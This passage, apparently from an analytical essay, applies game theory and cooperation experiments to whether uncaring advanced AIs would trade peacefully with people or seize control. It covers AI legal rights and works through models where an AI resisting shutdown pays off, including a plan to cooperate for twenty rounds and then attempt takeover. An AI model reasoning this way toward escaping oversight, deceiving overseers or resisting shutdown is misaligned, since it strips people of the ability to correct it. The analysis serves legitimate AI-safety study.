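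These arguments make it likely that an agent without care for others would defect if it were safe and profitable. Predicting that it *will* defect also requires showing that safe opportunities will arise and that the agent will recognise them. This difference is easy to miss. In the discussion under *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Byrnes at first wrote that a competent AI would be deceptive and adversarial whenever it wanted something that others didn't want it to have. Barnett objected that people with different goals often live together peacefully. Byrnes then changed the sentence to say that the AI would *brainstorm* deceptive strategies, and accepted that it might not find any good ones.

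Byrnes still expects such an AI to find good opportunities for crime quite often. In one example, an AI has a contract with people who are managing their side of it badly, and it could double its wealth by secretly starting a pandemic that killed them, with a 40 per cent chance of getting caught. If getting caught would cost it everything, the gamble multiplies its expected wealth by 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so an AI that valued every extra dollar equally would take it. But if it took ten such gambles, it would have only about a 0.6 per cent chance of getting away with all of them. An AI that wanted to be reasonably sure of achieving something would refuse. Whether crime looks worthwhile therefore depends partly on the agent's attitude to risk, which greater foresight would not obviously change.

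Byrnes has a better argument, which concerns the people who enforce the rules. Byrnes roughly estimates that 99 per cent of people care about their society's norms as ends in themselves, and they will shame and punish violators even when doing so hurts their own interests. Police officers and judges come from this population. If nearly everyone were a calculating egoist, officials would enforce the rules only when they benefited from it, and cheats could bribe them. So the fact that cheats often fail in human societies is weak evidence that they would fail among AIs that didn't care about the rules.

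Barnett replies that people aren't born respecting property and contracts. On this view, societies adopted these institutions because they worked, people became attached to them afterwards, and rational AIs facing similar problems should develop similar motives. I find this more convincing as an explanation of why institutions spread than of why any particular agent obeys them.

 Hume's knave benefits from property rights too, and he can support them in public while he steals.

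Another commenter pointed out that companies and states pursue their own interests fairly ruthlessly, and that institutions still direct much of this toward useful ends. Byrnes answered that companies also capture their regulators, and have marketed cigarettes aggressively and sold leaded gasoline. The people who run companies also need breathable air, which limits how much damage they will accept. An AI might not have that reason for restraint.

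Optimists can also reply that an agent will find it hard to know when it can safely stop cooperating. An unguarded chance to seize power may be a test. If an AI can't tell, it has to include the chance of a test in *p*, and the more ambitious the crime, the more it stands to lose by guessing wrong. Byrnes expects a clever AI to be able to tell tests from real situations. How often it could do so depends on how good its overseers are, and they may be using capable AI systems themselves.

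The pessimists' argument is stronger over long periods, however, because deterrence has to work every time and an AI would need only one safe chance to take control. If the probability of such a chance were 1 per cent each year, the probability of at least one within fifty years would be about 40 per cent. Barnett would presumably say that institutions can reduce the yearly risk as they adapt, but they would have to keep reducing it as AI systems became more capable.

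The kind of defection that is safe also matters. Hume's knave steals in moderation because he lives off the society he cheats and would suffer if it collapsed. An AI that still depended on people might likewise embezzle money, but it would have good reason to keep the economy running and its human partners alive. An AI that could do without people would have no such reason, and if it were also strong enough, it wouldn't need to hide what it was doing. So evidence that AI systems can cheat without getting caught isn't enough to show that they would try to overthrow anyone.

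In another essay, which Pigden quotes, Hume advised designing governments as if every man were a knave, so that even knaves would find it in their interest to serve the public. He thought this assumption was false of most people, so honest people would be available to run the institutions. If Byrnes is right about advanced AI, the assumption would be true of AI systems, and any institution that relied on them for enforcement would have to work without honest officials.

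## The view that law can make cooperation the better choice

Salib and Goldstein assume that advanced AI systems will be misaligned and, much like Hume's knave, will keep an agreement only while it serves their goals. They argue that under present law, such an AI and the people around it would each do best to attack the other first. To change this, they propose giving AI systems the legal power to make contracts, own property, and sue anyone who harms them, as companies already can.

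Barnett also recommends letting AI systems own property and trade, but expects that most crime wouldn't be worth the risk for them even without those rights. Salib and Goldstein, by contrast, don't expect self-interest to prevent conflict until the law changes.

### Why each side would attack

An AI system now belongs to the company that made it, and the company can delete or retrain it at will. Salib and Goldstein expect companies to do this to any misaligned system, because one whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40 per cent is worth much less than a replacement with 80 per cent overlap. Deletion or retraining would stop the AI from achieving its goals, so it has a reason to resist. If it resists, the police, the courts and perhaps the army will take the owner's side, so the AI has a reason to disable them too. The company gets most of the benefit of replacing the AI, while everyone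 shares the risk that it fights back.

They reduce this to a game with two players, "humans" and "AIs". To attack is to try to disempower the other side for good, and for humans this includes shutting an AI down or retraining it. Milder attacks make little sense, because the victim could recover and strike back. To ignore is to leave the other side alone. The row player's payoff comes first:

| | Other attacks | Other ignores |
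|---|---|---|
| **Attack** | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| **Ignore** | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, even though it leaves the two sides with a total of 2,000 when they could have had 6,000.

The numbers are illustrative, but their order reflects the assumptions that war destroys things, that striking first beats defending, and that the winner can use what the loser had. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that other assumptions would produce a different game. If a lone attack were worth less than 3,000, perhaps because the attacker relied on the other side's work, neither side would want to attack while the other stayed peaceful. Salib and Goldstein chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to escape.

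Threatening an AI with punishment wouldn't help in this situation. The AI already expects people to delete it if they can, so the threat of a fine or a prison sentence wouldn't make its prospects any worse.

### A right not to be shut down

Suppose the law forbade people to delete an AI or rewrite its goals without its consent. Its owner could still make it spend nearly all its time on the owner's projects. In this version of the game, humans choose between exploiting the AI and ignoring it, and the AI chooses between attacking and obeying. Without this protection, humans who exploit an obedient AI get 5,000 and the AI gets 0. The protection transfers 1,500 to the AI, leaving humans with 3,500. The AI would rather obey than fight a war, which would give it 1,000, and humans would rather exploit the AI than ignore it, which would give them 3,000. Neither side gains by changing its choice,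 so there is no war.

This peace depends on people continuing to exploit the AI. If they left it alone, it would get 3,000 by obeying and 5,000 by attacking.

It is also fragile, because whether any transfer works depends on the exact payoffs. The transfer must be more than 1,000, or the AI will prefer war. It must also leave humans with more than 3,000, or they will do better to ignore the AI, which will then attack. When a lone attack is worth 5,000, any transfer between 1,000 and 2,000 meets both conditions. Salib and Goldstein then lower the value of a lone attack to 3,999. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but the transfer must now be more than 1,000 and less than 999, which is impossible. Nobody could measure real payoffs precisely enough to be confident that a workable transfer exists.

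The AI might not trust people to uphold the right anyway. Protecting the AI would leave people worse off, so it would expect them to withdraw the right when that suited them. If people thought the AI was becoming more powerful, they might also prefer to fight now rather than bargain later from a weaker position. Salib and Goldstein call this a Thucydides trap, after the Greek historian who thought Athens's growing power, and the alarm it caused in Sparta, had made war inevitable.

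Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players* describes a similar danger between states. A government that expected a rival to take over the world with AI would have a reason to destroy the rival first, and it might do so even if the AI it feared was impossible to build.

### Many small trades

People and AIs could not make themselves safe by signing a contract not to attack each other. If one side broke it by destroying the other, there would be no court left to hear the case. But courts can enforce small contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in return for computing time. If either side failed to deliver, the other could sue.

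Without a court, such an exchange is a prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 5, 1 and 0 as the standard game. A buyer who takes the goods without paying gets 5. In Salib and Goldstein's example, once the seller can sue, that buyer has to pay compensation and legal costs and ends up with 2. Honest dealing brings 3 and is now the better choice whatever the other side does.

The other two rights make contracts worth having. An AI that couldn't own property couldn't keep what it earned. If people could destroy AIs whenever they liked, the offers they made to AIs would be more like threats.

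Each side gains only 3 from a trade, compared with 5,000 from a successful attack, but they can trade many times and fight only once. After 1,667 trades, each side has earned 5,001, more than it could have got by attacking. So the peace comes from the value of the trade, and the law matters mainly because it makes the trade possible.

Filan (2025), in *44*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, asked Salib why reputation couldn't secure cooperation without any new rights. Companies usually deliver what they sell even when the customer would never bother to sue, because an angry customer can warn others. Salib agreed that reputation helps a lot, but said that it works best in small communities where the same people keep dealing with each other, and that in a larger economy it builds on law. If OpenAI took the money in its AI's wallet today, the law would treat that money as OpenAI's own, so an AI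 with an excellent reputation among its customers could still be unable to keep anything it earned from them.

### What the trade has to be worth

The figure of 1,667 assumes that a trade years from now matters as much as one today. In a footnote, Salib and Goldstein write that discounting would "simply mean more iterations were required". This is true only if the players are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if

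δ > 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

At 0.9995, the whole series is worth 6,000 and it takes 3,583 trades to pass 5,000, so the footnote is right in this case. At 0.999, the whole series is worth only 3,000, so the players would never reach 5,000 however long they traded, and each would do better to attack.

Whether 0.9994 is a demanding threshold depends on how often the two sides trade. In the interview with Filan, Salib imagined them choosing between war and trade each day. A daily discount factor of 0.9994 comes to about 0.80 over a year, so an AI could value next year's payoffs a fifth less than this year's and still prefer peace. If they traded once a month for the same payoff of 3, it could discount by only about 0.7 per cent a year, and even a 1 per cent yearly chance that people would stop being useful would make war the better choice. The result therefore depends on how much trade brings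 in each year compared with the value of a successful attack, which can't be worked out from illustrative numbers.

In one respect the model understates the case for peace. Two sides that leave each other alone originally get 3,000 each, but once they start trading, their payoff includes only the 3 per trade. People and AIs who traded would presumably still have their own resources. If so, trade would only have to be worth the remaining 2,000. That would take 667 trades without discounting, or a discount factor above 0.9985.

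The model also makes peace look much safer than it would be by assuming that an attacker's *total* payoff is 5,000, however much it has already earned from trade. An AI that attacks after 1,000 trades therefore loses the 3,000 it has earned and gains only 2,000 overall. After 1,667 trades, an attack would leave it worse off even if it knew there would be no more trade.

It's hard to see why an attacker would lose what it gained from past trade. Salib and Goldstein give the example of an AI that wants to discover prime numbers. If it had spent its earnings on finding primes, it would still know those primes after the war. If it keeps its past gains whether or not it attacks, they can't affect its decision, so only *future* trade can deter it. Without discounting, it would gain by attacking a peaceful partner whenever it expected fewer than 1,667 more trades, even if the two had traded peacefully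 for a century.

The formal argument in the appendix relies on the same assumption. It uses a game of exactly three rounds with smaller payoffs. Each side gets 4 per round if both cooperate and 2 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 10. If each side earns 1 in the first round and both then attack, the appendix gives each a total of 2 instead of adding the two payoffs to get 3, so the first-round gain is lost.

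A player who cooperates with the other for all three rounds earns 12. Under this rule, a player who attacks in the last round loses the 8 it has already earned and ends up with 10, so it does better to cooperate. If it could keep the 8, attacking would bring its total to 18. Both players would then attack in the last round. Expecting this, neither would have a reason to cooperate in the earlier rounds, and each would finish with 2 instead of 12.

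Salib and Goldstein write in another footnote that cooperation emerges only if the game has no fixed number of rounds. That would be correct if attackers kept their earnings, but the appendix derives cooperation in a game of fixed length by assuming that attackers lose them. Without this assumption, their conclusion can still hold, but only if neither side can foresee the end of trade and both have discount factors above 0.9994.

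The assumption is hard to defend by saying that the 5,000 is the attacker's share of everything that survives the war, including whatever it had earned before, because that amount should then grow as trade makes both sides richer. In the original game, a lone attacker gets 5,000 of the 6,000 that peace would have produced. After 1,667 trades, the two sides have created 10,002 between them. An attacker who could seize the same five-sixths share of that would get 8,335, compared with the 5,001 it had earned by trading.

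### The stag hunt

Even if trade is worth more than 5,000 to each side, mutual attack remains an equilibrium. Each side should trade if it expects the other to trade, but if it expects an attack, it should attack too, because it gets 1,000 by fighting and nothing otherwise. Salib and Goldstein call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, though either could catch a hare alone. Both would prefer the stag, but a hunter who waits for it while the other chases a hare goes hungry.

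Each side therefore has to be confident that the other won't attack, though it can be less confident when trade is worth more. Suppose a side has to choose once between attacking and trading. If trade is worth 5,001 to it, attacking is better when the chance that the other side will attack is above about 1 in 1,000. If trade is worth 6,000, attacking is better only when that chance is above one in two, and at 10,000, only when it is above five in six.

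Salib and Goldstein argue that cooperation is the rational choice partly because it is "risk-dominant", which roughly means that it is the better move for a player who thinks the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate. Cooperation passes that test only if trade is worth more than 6,000, which takes more than 2,000 trades without discounting. In the appendix, mutual cooperation brings 12 and a lone attack brings 10. If the other side is equally likely to attack or cooperate, both moves are worth 6 on average, so neither is risk-dominant, although Salib and Goldstein say that cooperation is. They accept that the two sides will need some further way to coordinate when the payoffs are close or when either side doubts that the other is rational.

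On this view, people can use law to show AI systems that they intend to cooperate. If people gave AI systems rights while they could still force those systems to work for nothing, they would give up something valuable. That sacrifice would be better evidence of their intentions than any promise.

But Salib and Goldstein also reassure readers that early rights could be reversed. They expect people to unite against AIs if some tried to seize power and failed, and don't think the rights would prevent that. This weakens the signal, because an AI that behaved well would still have to worry about losing its rights over something another AI had done.

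### How powerful the AI can be

The proposal is meant for AI systems of moderate power. Salib and Goldstein call a system low-power if people can reliably control it, and they expect rights to make little difference to how dangerous it is. They call a system high-power if it could reliably defeat humanity. The strongest of these would risk almost nothing by attacking and would have no need to trade. If the first AIs that people consider for rights are this strong, Salib and Goldstein write, "We are dead either way." Moderate systems are roughly as capable as people, give or take a wide margin, so they could win or lose a war.

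Salib and Goldstein think this middle range could be very wide, because comparative advantage might make human labor worth buying even after AIs surpass people at every task. But they accept that if people had nothing left to sell, an AI's best strategy would again be to seize their resources.

An AI could also use its rights to earn money, buy computers and weapons, and attack people once it was strong enough to win easily. Proponents of these rights reply that war is practically certain without them, so at worst the rights would delay it. They admit that people might have no hope of winning the delayed war.

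This reply depends heavily on the claim that war is certain without rights. Suppose people would lose half of all early wars and every late one. If an early war is certain without rights, people face a 50 per cent chance of defeat, so granting rights is safer as long as the chance of a late war is below 50 per cent. But if the chance of an early war is only 20 per cent, the chance of defeat without rights is 10 per cent, and granting rights is safer only if the chance of a late war is below 10 per cent. Someone who expects companies to control their systems fairly well could therefore accept the rest of the model and still reject the proposal.

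To keep moderate systems from becoming too powerful, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. The law could forbid AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, or to buy weapons or political influence. They would also deny AIs some rights that people have, including the rights to reproduce and to privacy. An AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for breaking these rules. Fines would do little to deter an AI that expected to be deleted anyway.

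An AI might still fear that people would let it earn a fortune and then tax it away. Salib and Goldstein point out that foreign companies, like AIs, can't vote, yet few governments tax them so heavily that their property rights become worthless, because that would destroy the benefits of dealing with them. That reassurance lasts only while people expect to gain more from future trade than from taking what the AI already has. The AI's restraint toward people likewise depends on whether it expects to gain more from trading with them than from taking what they have.

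### Hanson's case for shared law

With only two players, nobody else can defend the victim of an attack. The economist Robin Hanson instead imagines a society where many robots (his term for AI systems of all kinds) live under the same law as people.

In *Prefer Law to Values*, Hanson asks readers to imagine having to move to another country. Most would look for somewhere they could earn a good living without much fear of robbery or violence, and would care less about how the inhabitants answered a survey about their values. He thinks people should choose robots in the same way. If robots get what they want mainly by trading for it, and settle disputes by a law that everyone accepts, what they want doesn't matter much.

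Hanson compares planning for the later period, when robots are vastly more capable than people, to choosing a country to retire in. Retired people have little labor to sell, so they mostly need neighbors who respect their property. Hanson hopes robots will keep the peace with people through the same law they use among themselves. His argument is more ambitious than Salib and Goldstein's, which fails when human labor loses its value.

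In his follow-up, *Seek Peace, Not Values*, he says that robots could still be dangerous and that their values matter. But he thinks people worry too much about how far those values differ from their own. He thinks it would be more useful for people and robots to live intermingled, so that many alliances include both, and to use the same institutions.

Hanson says little about why powerful robots would uphold a law that protects the weak. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* tries to explain this by treating law as a commitment by a very large group to side with whoever is being robbed. Anyone who wants to rob a minority has to persuade members who hold most of the group's power to change sides at the same time. That is dangerous because each potential recruit can report the plot. Many recruits would also worry that another majority might later form and rob them. An AI could have both reasons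 to obey the law without caring about people at all.

Foresight Institute similarly argues that an agent that is one small player among many has an interest in upholding the rules that let it benefit from the others' work. These arguments only hold if power is spread out. An agent stronger than everyone else combined would not need to persuade anyone, and a few very strong agents could conspire more easily than millions of weaker ones. A commenter on Hanson's first post objected that the law would therefore need an effective way to stop anyone from centralizing power.

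The fear of being robbed next is also weaker if the victims are obviously different from everyone else. AIs could agree to rob humans and trust each other to stop there. For this reason, *Might law save us from uncaring AI* warns against having separate laws for humans and AIs, and suggests that people might be safer among many kinds of robots and human-robot mixtures, with no clear line between them.

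Under Salib and Goldstein's proposal, AIs would share contract and property law with people, but they would have no right to privacy or reproduction and would face special duties with unusually harsh penalties. Those rules might be necessary to stop AIs from becoming too powerful, but they would also draw a line between AIs and people that makes it easier for AIs to combine against people.

Advanced AIs might not need this kind of law among themselves. *The Rule of Law after the Anthropocene* (2024), a University of Oxford lecture abstract, attributes the value of law to human limitations. People can process only so much information, are prone to favoritism, and struggle to coordinate in large numbers without rules. Agents without these limitations have less reason to value the rule of law. AIs that could check each other's code, as FairBot does, might not need courts, and could then rob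 people without damaging any institution they depended on.

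## How patience and a foreseeable end change the choice

If two parties know when their dealings will end, cooperation between them can break down long before then.

### A known last round

Suppose two purely instrumental players know that they will play the standard prisoner's dilemma exactly ten times. In round ten, neither has to worry about a response, so both defect. In round nine, each knows that the other will defect in the next round whatever happens now, so both defect again. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier round. Each player ends up with a total of 10 instead of the 30 they would get if both always cooperated. More patience would not help, because the argument works for any discount factor. Grim trigger can't prevent this either, because the threat of defection in the last round doesn't deter a player who already expects it.

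However, to defect in round one for this reason, a player must be sure that the other will reason the same way in every later round, that the other is equally sure about them, and so on. *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) showed that a little doubt about this can restore cooperation until near the end of the game.

Suppose Ann and Bob each care only about their own payoff, but Ann thinks there is a small chance that Bob can only play tit-for-tat. If Bob defects when tit-for-tat would have cooperated, Ann learns that he is self-interested, and both defect in every round after that. Bob gains 2 by defecting but gives up the chance of an extra 2 in each of those rounds. While many rounds remain, he does better by imitating tit-for-tat.

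Ann has a reason to cooperate too, even if she strongly suspects that Bob is pretending. Suppose there are 100 rounds left and a 5 per cent chance that he is a tit-for-tat player. She could cooperate until he first defects and then defect for good. This earns her 200 more than mutual defection throughout if he is a tit-for-tat player, and at worst 1 less if he isn't, so on average she gains at least 9.

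Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the length of the game. With the standard payoffs and a 10 per cent chance of tit-for-tat, by their formula Bob imitates it as long as more than 62 rounds remain. If the chance is only 1 per cent, he imitates it until 602 rounds remain, so he still does so for most of a 10,000-round game. They point out that these limits are loose, so cooperation may well last longer.

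Bob may behave this way even when Ann knows that he is calculating, as long as he isn't sure that she knows. He tries to fool her, and she plays along because she benefits.

But only some kinds of doubt can sustain cooperation. In another version of the model, a player might enjoy mutual cooperation too much to be tempted to cheat a cooperator. If everyone knows that Bob doesn't feel this way, both players defect from the start, even if Bob is unsure about Ann. If each is unsure about the other, they can cooperate until the last few rounds, but only if each expects the other to cooperate. So if people became certain that every advanced AI was the pure calculator Byrnes expects, an AI's hope that people might be kinder would not be enough to sustain cooperation in this version of the game.

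Doubt about the length of the game can also support cooperation. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* describes players who always know the number of rounds to within one, and nearly always know it exactly. This small gap in their shared certainty is enough to make cooperation possible in equilibrium.

### Experiments without a known end

Experimenters study games without a known end by stopping them at random. After each round, the game continues with a fixed probability that the players know, and this probability serves as the discount factor. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2018) survey this work in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, pooling the raw data from 15 papers. In these experiments, 2,415 people made 157,170 choices under 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probability. A few of the combinations were single-round games, included for comparison.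 Each person played at least seven games, so they could learn from experience.

People responded more strongly to the chance of another round once they had experience with the game. For one set of payoffs, Dal Bó and Fréchette estimate that raising this chance from about 10 to about 90 per cent increases cooperation in the opening round from 49 to 62 per cent in people's first game, and from 20 to 81 per cent by their fifteenth.

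People also cooperated more when the continuation probability was above the theoretical threshold, meaning it was high enough for steady cooperation to be an equilibrium. In the opening round of the fifteenth game, 53 per cent cooperated when it was above the threshold, compared with 17 per cent when it wasn't. Nearly half therefore defected even when they could have sustained cooperation, and cooperation rates varied widely with the payoffs. At a continuation probability of 87.5 per cent, which was far above the threshold in both cases, 86 per cent of people cooperated at the start of their seventh game under one set of payoffs, but only about a third did under another.

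In the less cooperative case, someone who cooperated with a defector lost about ten times as much as in the other case, relative to what the pair could gain by cooperating. The threshold leaves out this loss because it assumes the other player is already willing to cooperate, which real players don't know.

In the standard game with a discount factor of 0.9, a player choosing between grim trigger and permanent defection does better with grim trigger if the chance that the other player also chooses it is above about 6 per cent. If cooperating with a defector brings −15 instead of 0, that chance must be above 50 per cent, even though the minimum discount factor for a cooperative equilibrium is still one half.

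This required confidence predicts behavior better than the equilibrium threshold does. At the start of their fifteenth game, 63 per cent of people cooperated when it was no more than 50 per cent, which makes cooperation risk-dominant, compared with only 20 per cent when it was higher. But risk dominance did not guarantee that most people would cooperate, and cooperation was high only when a player needed very little confidence in the other. So a long future may not be enough to make cooperation attractive to someone who would be ruined by a single betrayal.

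People's confidence depended on their earlier games. They were 12 percentage points more likely to open a game by cooperating if their previous partner, usually a different person, had done so. They were also 6 points more likely to open by cooperating if their previous game had lasted fifteen rounds rather than five. Two groups with the same payoffs and the same patience could end up cooperating at different rates because of early luck.

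Most of the behavior fits three strategies: permanent defection, grim trigger and tit-for-tat. Few people cooperated unconditionally. This is roughly what the theory of repeated games predicts, although people who dislike being cheated might behave the same way without calculating anything.

### Experiments with a known end

A known end reduces cooperation. In *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, Dal Bó found that people cooperated more in games that stopped at random than in fixed-length games of the same expected length. But they still cooperated far more in the fixed-length games than backward induction predicts.

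In *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2018) tried to explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree about whether people learn to defect sooner as they gain experience. They reanalysed five of these experiments and ran a new one with students at New York University, who played 20 or 30 games of four or eight rounds each, with changing partners. Mutual cooperation always paid 51 and mutual defection 39. A lone defector got 63 and the cooperator 22 in the "easy" version, compared with 87 and 5 in the "difficult" version.

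The table gives cooperation rates from the sixteenth game onward. The confidence needed, calculated with Embrey and colleagues' formula, is again how likely the other player must be to use grim trigger for grim trigger to do as well as permanent defection.

| Version | Confidence needed | Cooperation in first round | Cooperation in last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, 8 rounds | 19% | 88% | 3% |
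| Difficult, 8 rounds | 41% | 57% | 4% |
| Easy, 4 rounds | 41% | 45% | 4% |
| Difficult, 4 rounds | 100% | 20% | 3% |

Backward induction predicts zero in every cell of the last two columns, which is nearly right for the last round but badly wrong for the first.

One explanation is that people struggle to reason backward through many rounds. If so, they should have cooperated more in the difficult eight-round game than in the easy four-round one. But Embrey and colleagues chose the payoffs so that both games required the same confidence that the other player would cooperate, and first-round cooperation did not differ by a statistically significant amount. A longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable, which a more intelligent player would notice too.

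With experience, people settled on cooperating up to a certain round and defecting from then on. The best response to someone who plans to defect in round seven is to defect in round six, so cooperation gradually ended earlier. In the easy eight-round game, the most common point of breakdown moved one round earlier for every ten games played. People also learned not to defect in the opening rounds, so first-round cooperation went up. These two changes can cancel out in the averages, which helps explain why earlier experiments seemed to disagree.

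Embrey and colleagues then fitted a learning model to each participant and simulated up to 1,000 games. In three of the four versions, cooperation soon fell below 10 per cent. In the easy eight-round version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80 per cent for a long time, though it was still slowly falling. They could not rule out that the decline would eventually level off.

A much longer experiment suggests that it can level off. For *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) brought the same people back online for twenty consecutive weekdays in August 2015. The 94 who stayed to the end played up to 400 ten-round games each, with anonymous partners drawn at random. In each round, both players earned 5 if they both cooperated and 3 if they both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned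 7 and the cooperator 1.

For about the first week, defection spread from the last round to earlier ones, as in the shorter experiments, and then stopped spreading. Thirty-six people, or almost 40 per cent, went on cooperating until their partner defected, even though this earned them less than the others on every day after the first. The rest learned to defect in the last few rounds. One participant described starting out cooperatively, repeatedly getting cheated in the final rounds, and then defecting in the tenth round, later in the ninth and finally in the eighth. Even so, overall cooperation stayed above 84 per cent throughout.

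Mao and colleagues ran simulations to test whether the resilient cooperators were keeping the other players from defecting earlier. When every simulated player was calculating, defection spread back to the first round. When 40 per cent were resilient cooperators, the calculating players cooperated until around round eight, and cooperation remained stable for 4,000 games. Defection spread back to the first round unless resilient cooperators made up more than about 10 per cent of the population.

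This is close to the situation that Kreps and colleagues described, except that the cooperators really existed. Their reasons for cooperating are less clear. In an exit survey, some mentioned their partner's welfare, some fairness or guilt, and some their own long-run interest. Participants could also have guessed that they would keep meeting the same people, so cooperation might be harder to sustain among strangers.

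The experiment gives some hope that calculating agents will cooperate in a mixed population. But the calculating players cooperated because enough of the others refused to defect first, and they exploited those others near the end of each game. A cooperator cheated in the last round lost 4 points and could start again a few minutes later. Victims of a successful seizure of power would have no such chance. If every advanced AI is a calculating player, people would have to be the ones who refuse to defect first.

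### When patience favors seizing control

In all these games, defecting does not reduce the other player's ability to respond. If an agent could permanently remove that ability, defecting would bring it a lasting gain, which is worth more to a more patient agent. Skaperdas and Syropoulos (1996) demonstrate this possibility in *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?*, using a model of conflict over time in which outcomes become more wasteful as agents value the future more.

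Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, applies similar reasoning to an AI that people might shut down. The AI earns 1 in every round that it runs. While people control it, they shut it down for good with probability *p* each round. If it never resists, its expected earnings are worth

1 + δ(1 − *p*) + δ²(1 − *p*)² + … = 1/(1 − δ(1 − *p*)).

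Alternatively, the AI can take control now. It then earns nothing in the current round and pays a one-off cost *C*, but nobody can ever shut it down. This is worth

δ + δ² + δ³ + … − *C* = δ/(1 − δ) − *C*.

With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown each round, staying under control is worth about 50.25 to the AI and escaping is worth 99 − *C*, where *C* is what it loses by escaping. The AI therefore does better to escape if *C* is below about 48.75, or nearly forty-nine rounds' earnings. Saklakov models an AI that cares about people by making *C* enormous, because such an AI would count harm to them as its own loss.

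At a discount factor of 0.9, staying is worth about 9.17 and escaping is worth 9 − *C*, so the AI would not escape even if *C* were zero. It values the later rounds too little to give up one round's earnings for them. With a 1 per cent risk of shutdown and *C* at zero, escape becomes worthwhile only at a discount factor above about 0.91.

Saklakov assumes that an attempt to take control always succeeds. If a failed attempt would leave the AI with nothing, the AI should try only when the chance of success times the value of escaping exceeds the value of staying. The last column of the table gives the chance of success the AI would need if trying had no other downside.

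| Discount factor | Shutdown risk per round | Value of staying | Value of certain, free escape | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1% | 9.17 | 9 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.99 | None | 100 | 99 | Never worthwhile |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | Above 92% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | Above 51% |
| 0.999 | 1% | 90.99 | 999 | Above 9% |

Greater patience makes the AI willing to accept much worse odds of success. At a discount factor of 0.99, it needs slightly better than an even chance, but at 0.999 it would accept one chance in ten. In an ordinary repeated game, the risk that the relationship will end works like impatience and makes cheating more tempting. Here the AI can try to remove the threat, so the more it values the future, the more it will risk to do so.

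Lowering the risk of shutdown has the opposite effect. At 0.99, with a shutdown risk of 0.1 per cent, an escape attempt is worthwhile only if it is more than 92 per cent likely to succeed. The risk would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 before an escape that involved no loss and was certain to succeed stopped being worthwhile. But people would then be giving up most of their ability to correct the AI's mistakes, and the AI would have to believe this.

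The result depends on what the AI would earn on its own. Saklakov assumes that it earns the same with or without people. If it relied on them for half its earnings, then at a discount factor of 0.99, free and certain escape would be worth 49.5, and with a shutdown risk of 1 per cent the AI would do slightly better to stay. If it could instead earn 2 per round by taking people's resources, escape would be worth 198, and the AI would have a reason to take control even with no risk of shutdown.

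Saklakov also treats the shutdown risk as fixed, however the AI behaves. In reality, people would be more likely to shut down an AI they had caught plotting than one with a good record. That would give a patient AI a stronger reason to cooperate, or at least to appear to. But fear could also raise the risk, since people and the AI would each have a reason to strike first, as in Salib and Goldstein's game. Saklakov argues that peace can be an equilibrium only if taking control would leave the AI worse off.

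Finally, the AI in the model decides only once, because waiting would not improve its prospects. Suppose instead that its chance of success is 30 per cent now but will be 90 per cent in twenty rounds. At a discount factor of 0.99 and a shutdown risk of 1 per cent, an immediate attempt is worth about 30 and never trying is worth 50. Cooperating for twenty rounds and then trying is worth about 76, after allowing for the chance of shutdown in the meantime. A patient agent would choose this plan, which amounts to a treacherous turn.

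*Formal Analysis* concludes that a powerful AI with long-term goals will turn against people unless they align it well or constrain it strongly. The model doesn't support so broad a conclusion, because it assumes that the AI's attempt to take control will succeed and that the AI doesn't need people. The optimists' argument that foresight leads to cooperation has a similar weakness, because it assumes that others will still be able to respond. At a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that cheats a grim-trigger partner in the standard game gains 2 and gives up future payoffs worth 198. An agent with the same patience would accept a loss of up to 48.75 to take control in Saklakov's model. So foresight gives an agent reason to avoid mistreating those who will be able to respond, but it can also give the agent reason to take away their ability to respond.

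## Whether cheating is noticed and remembered

In most of the repeated games described so far, a victim always knows when the other player has cheated, but real victims often don't. A customer may not realise that a builder used cheaper materials, and an employer may never notice that a bookkeeper is taking money.

### How likely detection has to be

Suppose that two players are cooperating in the standard game, and that the victim notices a single act of cheating with probability *q*. If the victim notices, both defect from then on, as under grim trigger. If not, they carry on cooperating. The cheat gains 2 now and risks losing 2 in every later round, a loss worth 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cheating brings no advantage if

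2 ≤ 2*q*δ/(1 − δ), and so *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

An 11 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter cheating when the discount factor is 0.9, but when it is 0.5 the victim has to notice every time.

The chance has to be higher if the cheater has more to gain or the victim is more forgiving. The table compares the standard game with two variants, one in which cheating gains 10 instead of 2 and one in which the victim goes back to cooperating after three rounds of mutual defection.

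| Discount factor | Standard game | Cheating gains 10 | Victim forgives after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | Never enough | Never enough |
| 0.9 | 11% | 56% | 41% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 5% | 34% |

Foresight does much less to prevent cheating if victims soon forget. When punishment is permanent, even a tiny risk of detection deters a very patient agent. When punishment lasts three rounds, a cheat can lose at most 6, so the chance of detection must be at least a third to deter cheating, however patient the agent is.

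### How strangers can enforce cooperation

A victim who never meets the cheat again can't punish them, but other people can. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others, so if someone refuses to help a stranger, other people may later refuse to help them.

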